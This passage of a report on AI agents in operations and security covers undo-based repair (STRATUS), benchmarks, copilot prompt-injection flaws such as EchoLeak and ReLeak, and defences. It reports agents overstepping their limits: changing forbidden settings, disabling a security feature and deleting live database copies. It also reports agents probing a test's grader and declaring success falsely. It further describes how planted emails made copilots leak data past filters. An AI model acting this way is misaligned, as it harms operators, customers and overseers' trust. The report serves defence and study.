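4. If the severity is the same or lower, STRATUS keeps the changes. If it is higher or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a failing machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 while the services restart elsewhere. The severity then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to its earlier state, with a severity of 15.

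Chen and colleagues prove that the severity measured after any repair attempt never exceeds its starting value. This holds because reading changes nothing, STRATUS keeps only repairs that have not raised the severity, and undoing any other repair restores the earlier value. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

The proof also does not cover what happens during the repair. Customers may have been unable to pay while the severity was at 30. If the weights are chosen carelessly, a repair could take down the payment service to silence several minor alerts and still count as an improvement.

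More seriously, the formula has no term for lost records or loosened permissions. Suppose the web shop can't read its customer database because its account lacks one permission. If an agent gives the account full administrator rights, the alert clears and the severity falls. STRATUS would then keep the change, just as it would keep a correct repair, unless another alert covers excessive permissions.

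The lock covers only STRATUS's own agents. If an engineer changes the same setting during a repair, restoring the recorded state may erase the engineer's work. A company that adopts this design should extend the lock to its staff and other automation, or have the undo step stop when it finds a change the agent didn't make.

### What happened without undo

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo by removing it. All three versions in the table used GPT-4o on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems.

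| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Try only one repair | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

The first plan worked in two problems. Further attempts solved one more when each started from the state the previous attempt had left, and seven more when the previous attempt was undone first. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs damage the system further and make it progressively harder to fix. The finding also applies to human operators, who should restore the original settings before trying a second repair.

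The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the full system's success rate runs from 39% to 91%. A better model may also get its first plan right more often, in which case undo would help less.

SREGym offers a partial check with newer models, although several of its researchers also worked on Stratus. With Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, Stratus repaired 78.5% of the problems and Claude Code 75.6%. With noise, Stratus fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%. Stratus may have undone some good repairs because a passing disturbance raised the severity just as they finished. The averages can't confirm this, but an organisation could reduce the risk by measuring severity for several minutes before deciding whether to undo a repair.

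Nearly all of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, finds that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### Changes that no rollback reverses

Undo works well for Kubernetes settings. An administrator declares how the system should look, for example "three copies of the shop's checkout service", and Kubernetes works to make the running system match. STRATUS saves the earlier version of each setting before changing it, and undoes a repair by restoring the saved versions in reverse order.

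Deleted data needs different treatment, because there may be no earlier version to restore. STRATUS permits only actions that it has an operation to undo. It refuses other destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones. For example, "delete this file" becomes "move this file to a backup volume". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands. Recoverable actions can also lose data. STRATUS can restore a deleted pod from its recorded description, but anything that existed only in the pod's memory, such as half-completed orders, is lost.

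The team also names interactions with outside systems as a limit. If an agent restarts a mail service and the service sends 10,000 customers a second copy of their invoice, restoring its settings doesn't recall the emails. The same is true of a payment, or a password the agent has written to a public log. The company can refund the payment and change the password, but these are new actions with their own drawbacks, and someone may have already used the password.

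A similar failure can follow from a lost reply. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, warn that an agent may repeat an external action, apply only part of a change or fall back to a mode with weaker policy enforcement, while the service still appears healthy. For example, an agent that gets no reply from a card processor might send the charge again. Payment systems commonly prevent this by attaching a unique number to each charge and ignoring any repeat of that number, and an agent's tools should do the same.

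Inspecting a system can change it. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a damaged database whose recent changes were in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying that file could make the database software discard data needed for the recovery. Of the 18 combinations of agent and model tested, 13 made this mistake at least once. STRATUS would prevent its diagnosis agent from issuing commands that it recognises as changes, but a command that opens a database looks like reading. For damaged storage, the safe first step is to copy everything and let the agent examine the copy.

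### Side effects that a success score hides

Fu and colleagues compared Incident-Arena with twelve other benchmarks on whether they check for collateral damage or changes outside the task. They found no such check in AIOpsLab, ITBench or SREGym. Among the live tests, they found a full check in DBA-Bench, a 2026 test of database repair, and a partial one in InfraBench. Fu and colleagues have an interest in presenting their own benchmark as the most complete, but the way the older tests define success supports the comparison. For example, AIOpsLab would count a run as a success if the agent fixed the shop but deleted an unrelated archive, because every service would still be running.

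Incident-Arena fails such runs. Agents changed a setting that the task did not permit in 448 of the 1,948 failures, or about 15% of all 3,000 runs. For 439 of them the researchers had a record of the setting:

| What the agent changed | Runs |
|---|---|
| A setting in a different subsystem from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right subsystem | 70 |
| The right setting, but beyond its permitted limit | 57 |
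| Protected settings of the database server | 51 |

Some of these changes may have been harmless, since the benchmark counts any departure from the permitted list. But agents also spoiled repairs they had already completed. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. About half of these failed a safety check, most often because the agent moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time. Agents that left the system alone after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Agents may have made more changes when faults were harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that the changes caused the difference.

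In another 782 failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. Gao and colleagues found a similar decline, with agents passing 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents fail to clean up in general.

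Gao and colleagues also had a language model search the agents' commands for dangerous ones. It flagged 27 of 16,511, and 22 of those were attempts to inspect the test's grading system. The other five included deleting live copies of a database, wiping a machine to make it rejoin its group, and switching off a security feature on a seven-machine system because one of its rules was in the way. Such commands were rare, but a single one can destroy a database, and the review didn't establish that the remaining commands were safe.

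In another InfraBench task, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, some agents corrected a mismatched security key but made a neighbouring server unreachable. They received partial credit for fixing the key, so a manager who saw only the score would not know that the server was unreachable.

Fu and colleagues also cite two other 2026 tests. In DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. In the other test, coding agents given vague instructions for operating software overstepped the limits of their task in 56% to 68% of runs. Managers often give vague instructions, such as "clean up the old test servers", so this test may be closer to ordinary work than one with carefully worded instructions.

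Better tools may not reduce collateral damage by themselves. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot experiment on computer networks, agents completed more tasks when their tools bundled several steps into one change that either succeeded or failed as a whole, but the rate of collateral damage didn't change. The agents usually gave up rather than damage neighbouring systems, and the network also kept each customer's traffic separate. With 4 to 20 runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, but it supports using the environment to limit how much damage an agent can do, instead of relying on the agent's tools.

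Wrong-environment errors remain largely unmeasured. Each Incident-Arena test runs in its own newly built cloud, so the agent can't mistake the live shop for the test copy. To measure this error, researchers would have to give an agent credentials for two nearly identical environments and count how often it changes the wrong one.

### Dry runs, reviewed plans and direct execution

A dry run simulates a command without changing anything, and a change plan, such as the one Terraform produces, lists what would change. Both come before the change, while STRATUS's severity check comes after it and catches different errors.

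| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Malformed commands and references to things that don't exist | Valid commands that do the wrong thing |
| Reviewed change plan | Wrong targets, unexpected deletions, broader permissions | Effects that appear only when the system runs |
| Execution with a check and undo | A measurable decline in the service | Irreversible harm and anything the check doesn't measure |
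| Direct execution | Nothing before the change takes effect | All of the above |

STRATUS combines two of these methods: Chen and colleagues also tell the repair agent to try commands as dry runs where possible. A company can enforce this instruction by having the policy decision point refuse any change without a recorded successful dry run. The experiment that removed undo didn't measure the effect of dry runs separately, so it can't show how many errors they prevented.

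Incident-Arena gives a rough idea of what a plan could add. In 448 runs, the agent made changes that violated a list of permitted settings and limits. Software could have checked each proposed change against that list and blocked the forbidden ones before they took effect. A plan would have been much less useful for the 782 repairs that didn't last, or for the 756 failures in which the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits, because those errors become visible only when the system runs. Some runs belong to more than one of these groups.

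The benchmark could use a narrow list because the fault was known in advance. In a working cloud the list has to be broader, so it will let some bad changes through, and a person may need to read the plan. Suppose the web shop loses $6,000 an hour while it is down, so a five-minute review costs $500. If 15% of the agent's proposals contain a forbidden change, as in Incident-Arena, and the reviewer catches all of them, the review pays for itself when such a change would cause more than about $3,300 of damage on average. Restarting the wrong service probably costs less than that, but deleting the order database costs far more.

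The case for reviewing a plan first is much stronger for housekeeping, because the work can wait and the plan would show whether the live shop's database is among the objects to delete. The reviewer has to approve that exact plan, and the software should not run it if the resources have changed since. Otherwise the agent could get approval to delete three objects and then run a new command that deletes thirty.

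## Security research on enterprise copilots

A change plan can stop an agent from deleting the wrong database, but it does little to stop a copilot from leaking a document, because a leak changes nothing in the company's systems. Most of the public evidence on such leaks comes from security researchers, who look for ways to make a product fail, report what they find to the vendor and publish it after the vendor fixes the problem. Their work shows what attackers could do, but rarely how often such attacks have happened.

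### How a copilot that only reads can leak data

An attacker can plant an instruction in a supplier's email, and the copilot's search will retrieve that email whenever it seems relevant to a project manager's question, even if the manager never opens it. The model then receives the planted instruction along with the manager's request and company documents such as a price comparison, and it can't reliably distinguish the attacker's instruction from the manager's.

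Web search also gives attackers an opening, because it adds pages written by strangers to the model's input. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also mention phishing emails that target an AI agent monitoring a mailbox, rather than the employee, and cause it to download malware.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes a "lethal trifecta" that lets an attacker steal data through a copilot: access to private data, exposure to the attacker's text, and a way to send data out. He had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. A copilot that reads only public web pages has no private data to steal, and one that reads only documents by trusted staff never sees the attacker's text. A copilot that can't send data out can still be misled, but the data stays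 in the company.

The route out is the hardest of the three to recognise, because it doesn't have to be a "send" button. To display a picture from the web, a program requests it from a server, and the address in that request can carry other information. A copilot that its owners call read-only may therefore still be able to transmit data.

Closing every route doesn't make the copilot's answers trustworthy. Planted text could make a summary leave out a price increase or give the wrong bank account for the next invoice. The manager would then cause the harm by acting on the answer, with nothing on the screen to suggest an attack.

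### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. A stranger could exploit it by sending an employee a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context, meaning the material it had gathered to answer a request. This might be mail, documents or chats, depending on the request and the employee's permissions.

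*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack on a commercial Microsoft product that didn't require the employee to click on anything. Microsoft had active safeguards, including a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a function that removes links, but the attack got past both.

Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. But they didn't know about the flaw during the roughly four months between the report and the fix, so they couldn't protect themselves against it specifically. A company that had already kept its most sensitive files out of Copilot's reach would have had less sensitive data at risk.

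GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the flaw's official record, which includes two severity scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 ("high"). Both agreed that the attack was easy and required no user action. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might also alter some data.

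SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in real attacks. CISA's 14 June 2025 entry in the official record also lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft's statement is the strongest evidence because the company runs the servers and can search their logs. But Microsoft also had the most to lose by reporting an attack, and a theft that looks like an ordinary Copilot request may be hard to find in the logs.

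EchoLeak proves that one email could steal data from the version of Copilot that Microsoft shipped. It can't show how many companies lost data or how likely the next attack is, because the researchers chose their target and kept working until they succeeded. The severity scores don't show this either, because they measure how bad an attack would be. The GCVE page includes an automated forecast, which in November 2026 put the probability of exploitation at about 7%, higher than for 94% of known flaws. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a year and a half earlier, so the forecast is a poor guide to the danger for any Copilot customer.

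### The weakness returned in 2026

The EchoLeak fix blocked one attack but did not remove the underlying weakness. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after a single click. On 3 December, the researchers who had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published ReLeak, a set of three more flaws that required no click.

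ReLeak also began with an email that Copilot processed while answering an ordinary request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways to extract data. The first used images that Microsoft's search engine fetched, and the second used documents that Copilot generated and Microsoft's background services then processed. The third used the environment in which Copilot runs program code, which was less isolated than Microsoft intended. In the first two cases, other Microsoft services transmitted the data, so someone inspecting only Copilot could easily have missed the problem.

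Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, before Cato published them. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. Cato's statement is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Cato can't see every Copilot customer's logs.

Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it may benefit from that conclusion. The number of published flaws is also a bad measure of progress, because researchers with better tools may find more flaws even in a product that is becoming safer. Cato's team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, so it could try far more of them than people could by hand. But attackers can use the same tools, and a vendor that closes each attack route only after someone finds it leaves customers exposed to the next one.

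### What filters achieve in experiments

A filter is meant to remove planted instructions from incoming text before it reaches the model. Even a very accurate filter leaves an attacker a good chance of success, because the attacker can easily send more emails. If the filter stops 99% of malicious messages and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real mistakes are rarely independent, but an attacker who can see which messages fail may do better than this estimate.

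Filters also make a copilot less useful. In a company that receives 50,000 legitimate messages a day, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.5% would hide 250 of them from the copilot. If one of those is the supplier's warning that a delivery will be late, the manager's summary won't mention it.

Training the model to resist planted instructions has a similar problem, because a low success rate for known attacks is not evidence of safety against new ones. The US AI Safety Institute (2025), in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with mail, files and payments. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack, written for the test, succeeded in 81%. When the testers tried each attack in one group 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57%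 to 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models probably resist more of these attacks.

Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Few criminals would put as much effort into one mailbox, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to an average.

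### Designs that limit the agent after it reads

The alternative is to assume that some planted text will get through and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. The first model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
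2. The second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the plan calls for. It has no tools.
3. The ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against fixed rules before every action.

If the manager asks the copilot to send the supplier the delivery date from the latest schedule, the plan is to send one fact to one recipient. A sentence planted in the schedule can't add the price comparison as an attachment, because the model that reads the sentence can't change the plan. The design protects the choice of actions much better than the accuracy of what the agent reads, so the planted sentence could still supply a false delivery date.

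CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap might be larger at a company, depending on the work. An agent can't fully plan its response to a request such as "do whatever the customer asks in this email" before it reads the email, and attackers would want to exploit that kind of request.

Most companies can't rebuild their copilot, but they may be able to apply a simpler rule through a policy decision point. Once the copilot has read anything from outside the company during a task, it may show an answer or save a draft, but it may not send or share anything or contact an outside address. The manager then has to press "send" on each reply to a supplier, which takes a few seconds. As with the earlier rule for customer data, the restriction must also apply to a second agent, even if that agent has read only a summary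 of the supplier's email.

Limits on what a copilot can do are also software and can have flaws, as the leaky code environment in ReLeak shows. But engineers can locate a flaw in a limit, repair it and test the repair. When a filter misses one unusual phrasing, they have to guess which others it will miss. Filters are worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but they are a poor reason to give a copilot more permissions, because its owner can't predict how well they will work against the next attack.

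### Three failures that need no planted text

A copilot can also reveal information even when every message it reads is harmless. Three faults can cause this, and fixing one does not fix the others. A useful check is whether the employee could have opened the file without the copilot.

| Failure | Could the employee open the file directly? | What has gone wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversharing | Yes | Someone gave too many people access | Correct the sharing settings |
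| Confused deputy | No | The agent used its own, broader permissions | Check the requester's permissions as well |
| Label failure | Often yes | The copilot processed a file it should have ignored | Repair the product and test the label |

### Files that too many people can open

In a fictional TikTok sketch that circulated in late 2026, an employee asks Copilot to help with her performance goals and learns from a restructuring document that her job may end in February. John (2026) reported in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts consider such leaks a real risk, because employees often have permission to see far more than anyone intended.

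Old sharing settings, public links and large groups produce such permissions. These permissions caused less trouble before copilots because an employee had to know that a file existed or spend hours looking for it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* that designers of permission systems relied on this difficulty to deter curious staff, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

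Bargury says his company has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. He names no organisation, and the leaks he describes could have come from a confused deputy or an overshared file. His report that such leaks happen is credible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Fear of data leaks is easier to document than actual leaks. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. An organisation can delay a project without having had a leak, so the figure doesn't measure how often leaks occur.

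Correcting the sharing settings is the obvious fix, but a large company may have millions of files. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery is quicker. It hides chosen sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared files, from Copilot. Employees with access can still open the files directly, so this makes the files harder to find again but doesn't fix the permissions. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole and recommends detecting misuse and reacting fast. His company sells AI security, and detection comes too late if an employee has already read a layoff plan. It makes sense to close off the personnel, legal and merger files first, then use monitoring to find sites the company overlooked.

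### Agents with more permissions than the person asking

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, which prevents the ordinary form of the confused deputy attack, where someone tricks a program into using access they lack themselves. Agents with their own accounts are more exposed to this attack. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker gets in through a minor tool connected to the agent. The company has reviewed the agent's broad permissions only once, at installation.

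The agencies invented this scenario to explain the mechanism, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. An administrator can test for the mechanism by signing in as a junior employee, asking the agent for a file that this employee can't open, and checking what the agent returns.

The general fix is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have permission for it. The agencies' patching agent would then still install updates for an administrator but refuse to delete firewall logs for an employee who isn't allowed to delete them. A strict version of this rule would block some useful work, though. A calendar assistant must look at several people's diaries to find a free hour, and the employee asking has no right to read those diaries. A narrow tool solves this by returning only the free hours, without meeting names or attendees.

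An agent that runs on a schedule has no requester, so someone has to decide whose permissions it uses. A named owner with limited rights is a better choice than the administrator who installed the agent.

Checking the requester's permissions doesn't stop prompt injection. In EchoLeak, Copilot followed the attacker's instructions while using the employee's legitimate access, so a permission check would have passed.

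### A label that Copilot ignored

Companies can mark a document or email with a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that bars Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which this worked as intended. The tester sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content.

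In early 2026 the policy failed for two mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft opened an advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February, blamed a "code issue" and began deploying a fix within three hours, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers.

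In its statement, Microsoft says the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the messages were ones the user had written and stored in their own folders. Microsoft also says its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", which is true only in the sense that the settings hadn't changed. A policy that should have kept labelled mail out of Copilot did not do so, and Microsoft acknowledges in the same statement that Copilot should have excluded this content.

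Excluding labelled mail from Copilot matters even when the user wrote the email. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI system will process the client's documents, and the fault would have broken that promise without showing the documents to anyone new. Labelled mail that enters Copilot's context is also exposed to attacks like EchoLeak, though there is no evidence that anyone used the fault in such an attack.

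The Stack could not establish whether the fault began on 21 January or was only first reported that day, and Microsoft didn't answer its question about whether information had left any organisation. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) noted that Microsoft hadn't said how many organisations the fault affected. It also listed protected health information among the material Copilot had processed. The UK's National Health Service, which had flagged the fault internally, said that no patient information was exposed, according to the BBC report relayed by TahawulTech. Both accounts may be right, since Copilot can process a message without revealing it to another person.

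Labels can also fail to protect a file or email because the protection feature doesn't cover it. When Microsoft announced the email exclusion in 2025, it applied only to messages sent on or after 1 January 2025. The preview version also produced no alerts or audit records. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that a separate label setting, which stops Office services from analysing a file's content, covered only some of those services until Microsoft announced an extension in May 2026.

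A company can check its labels with the Project Bunny method. It would place a labelled test message with an invented name in every mail folder, add labelled files of each type, and ask Copilot about them after every product update. Testing only the inbox would have missed the 2026 fault.

### Copilot actions from least to most dangerous

The damage a misled copilot can do depends on what it is allowed to do with the information it has read. The table orders common actions by how much harm a mistake can cause and how easily someone can reverse it. The defaults assume that the company has blocked hidden ways for data to leave its systems.

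| Action | Typical serious mistake | Can someone undo it? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise for the user | Leaves out the price increase | Yes, if the user checks the source before acting | Automatic |
| Draft a reply | Includes confidential figures | Yes, until the user sends it | Automatic |
| Move mail to the deleted folder | Hides an urgent message | Yes, if someone notices before the folder empties | Automatic for narrow categories |
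| Send to a colleague | Tells the wrong person about a layoff | No, once the colleague has read it | Approval, except for fixed routine notices |
| Send outside the company | Gives a supplier its rivals' prices | No | Approval |
| Share a folder outside the company | Exposes every file in it, including later additions | Only future access | Approval, with an expiry date |
| Delete permanently | Destroys the only copy of a contract | No | Withhold from the copilot |

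Sharing ranks above sending because an email contains a fixed set of information, while a shared folder can keep leaking for months as staff add files. Deletion appears twice because the two versions are very different. Moving a message to the deleted folder is less dangerous than sending it to a stranger, as long as the folder keeps messages long enough for someone to notice the mistake.

The ranking also depends on the content. Permanently deleting a newsletter does no harm, but a summary can do serious harm if a manager relies on it to approve a payment. The actions in the first two rows are fairly safe only while users read what the copilot gives them. If a user sends every draft without reading it, the copilot in effect belongs in the fifth row.

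Even a routine notice to colleagues should wait for approval if the task has read anything from outside the company.

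## What logs, surveys and interviews show about working deployments

An approval rule works only if the person who receives the request examines it. Records of ordinary work give some idea of whether people do, and show which jobs staff give to a language model. But a company's logs rarely identify which alerts were real attacks, so they are better evidence of how people behave than of how often people or software make mistakes.

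### What analysts ask a language model

At eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems around the clock, 45 analysts had access to GPT-4 through a web page. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 3,090 queries they sent between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about commands, and many simply asked what a command did. Another 22% asked the model to write or improve text such as an incident description, and 11% were about code and scripts. In the case of the clerk's laptop, an analyst might paste in the command that the word processor launched, learn that it downloads a file, and then decide what to do.

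Daily queries grew from fewer than 10 in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. A few people accounted for much of the use. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly.

According to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*, only 4% of analysts' requests to ChatGPT-4 asked for a direct answer. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part in the study, concludes that analysts preferred to get evidence and context and make their own decisions. They may have, but they also had little choice, because the model had no connection to eSentire's systems or the internet and company policy barred them from giving it confidential information. A model without access to a customer's logs can't judge whether an alert is real. The same analysts might have delegated more to an agent that could search the SIEM.

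Singh and colleagues didn't assess whether GPT-4's answers were correct, and they had no comparison group without the model. Their study shows that some analysts found a 2023 model worth returning to, but it doesn't show that the model made them faster or more accurate.

Other researchers have gone to work inside SOCs. *Non Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn and colleagues, describes how two graduate researchers spent six months in a corporate SOC studying the introduction of language models. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) covers an assistant that researchers developed with SOC staff. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) covers an agent that researchers built, deployed and observed while working as analysts themselves. People who do the job notice things that a query log doesn't record, such as a question an analyst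 asks a colleague instead of the model. But they see only one workplace, and researchers who helped build a tool aren't neutral judges of it.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* also cites an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help were easier to read and could save effort. If a model's summary leaves out that the clerk's laptop also runs the payment software, a reviewer may approve isolating the laptop, which would stop the day's payments.

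### Faster work and correct work

Studies of productivity usually measure time. In 2024 Microsoft compared organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, its assistant for security staff, with a control group (*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, 2024). It later ran a randomised trial of an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report (Bono, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025). *DrP* (2025) describes Meta's platform for automating investigations of service failures, a useful comparison from outside security.

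| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* | Adopters and a control group, over three months | Incidents resolved 30% faster in the third month |
| *DrP* | Meta's incidents with and without the platform, over more than a year | Incidents resolved 20% faster on average |
| Bono | Analysts with and without the agent, assigned at random | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, and verdict accuracy 77% better |

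Microsoft's 2024 result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The reductions of 3% and 13% in the first two months could easily be due to chance. The 30% reduction in the third month is barely statistically significant, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Some of it may also come from other improvements that early adopters were making to their SOCs.

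Meta's figures have a similar problem, because engineers may have used the platform more for incidents that were easy to automate. Teams with at least ten "analyzers", the platform's automated investigations, resolved incidents 50% to 80% faster, while teams with fewer than five resolved them only 10% to 15% faster. Teams that set up many analyzers may also be better organised. Even so, well-maintained conventional automation may provide part of the gain that vendors attribute to agents.

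Time to resolution also doesn't show whether a closure was correct. In the triage experiments, the agent that closed 91 real attack alerts would have looked very efficient by this measure. Bono's trial is more informative because it measured accuracy as well as speed. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, a 77% improvement implies that analysts without the agent were right at most 56% of the time, since a higher baseline would put the group with the agent above 100%. A SOC whose analysts already judge 95% of reported emails correctly has much less to gain.

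The speed figure depends partly on the order of the queue. Suppose that 10 of 100 reported emails are malicious and an analyst reads one a minute. An analyst who reads them in order of arrival finds about one malicious email in the first ten minutes. If the agent moves eight of the malicious emails to the front, the analyst finds eight in that time. That is eight times the rate, but an analyst who reads all 100 emails finds ten either way. Finding them sooner is valuable because another employee may be about to open the same message. But if the analyst stops early, the two malicious emails that the agent ranked low remain unread.

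Bono also reports that analysts using the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails and weren't prone to rubber-stamping its "malicious" verdicts. This is encouraging, but a mistaken "harmless" verdict is more dangerous than a mistaken "malicious" one, because it gives the analyst a reason to move on rather than look at the email again.

### How much freedom users give an agent

The largest records of people supervising agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands. By default, it needed the user's approval before each action, but users could turn this requirement off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

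Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift in supervision from approving every step to watching and intervening. That can work well for programming, where a bad edit is usually easy to undo. It suits containment less well, because a command to isolate a server takes effect in seconds, and it doesn't suit sending email at all.

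Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared to be irreversible. A language model assigned these labels from the information in each request, so it could have missed a later human review or mistaken a test for a real action. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence of how SOCs supervise their agents. They also don't measure how many actions caused harm.

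People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Step-by-step approval will therefore be hardest to maintain on the long tasks where mistakes can build on one another.

None of these records shows how often a security agent isolates a healthy machine, or how long the employee waits to get it back. Suppose a company's software isolates 1,000 laptops a year and 99% of the isolations are correct, the level Microsoft claims for Defender, so ten employees lose a working laptop. The company loses a little over three hours of work if the SOC reverses each mistake in 20 minutes, but 80 hours if each employee loses an eight-hour day. A SOC could measure the error rate and the delay by recording when each isolation began, when someone recognised it as a mistake, and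 when the laptop worked again.

### Do people catch a dangerous request?

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show whether they review requests well. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does one who refuses 30 requests at random and lets about 29 of the dangerous ones through.

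Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not have run even if the tester had approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals.

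Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check, which uses a language model to evaluate each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Workload is a likely cause, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. If the decline carries over to a SOC, an analyst who has already approved 60 routine isolations offers little protection when the next request is to isolate the payment server.

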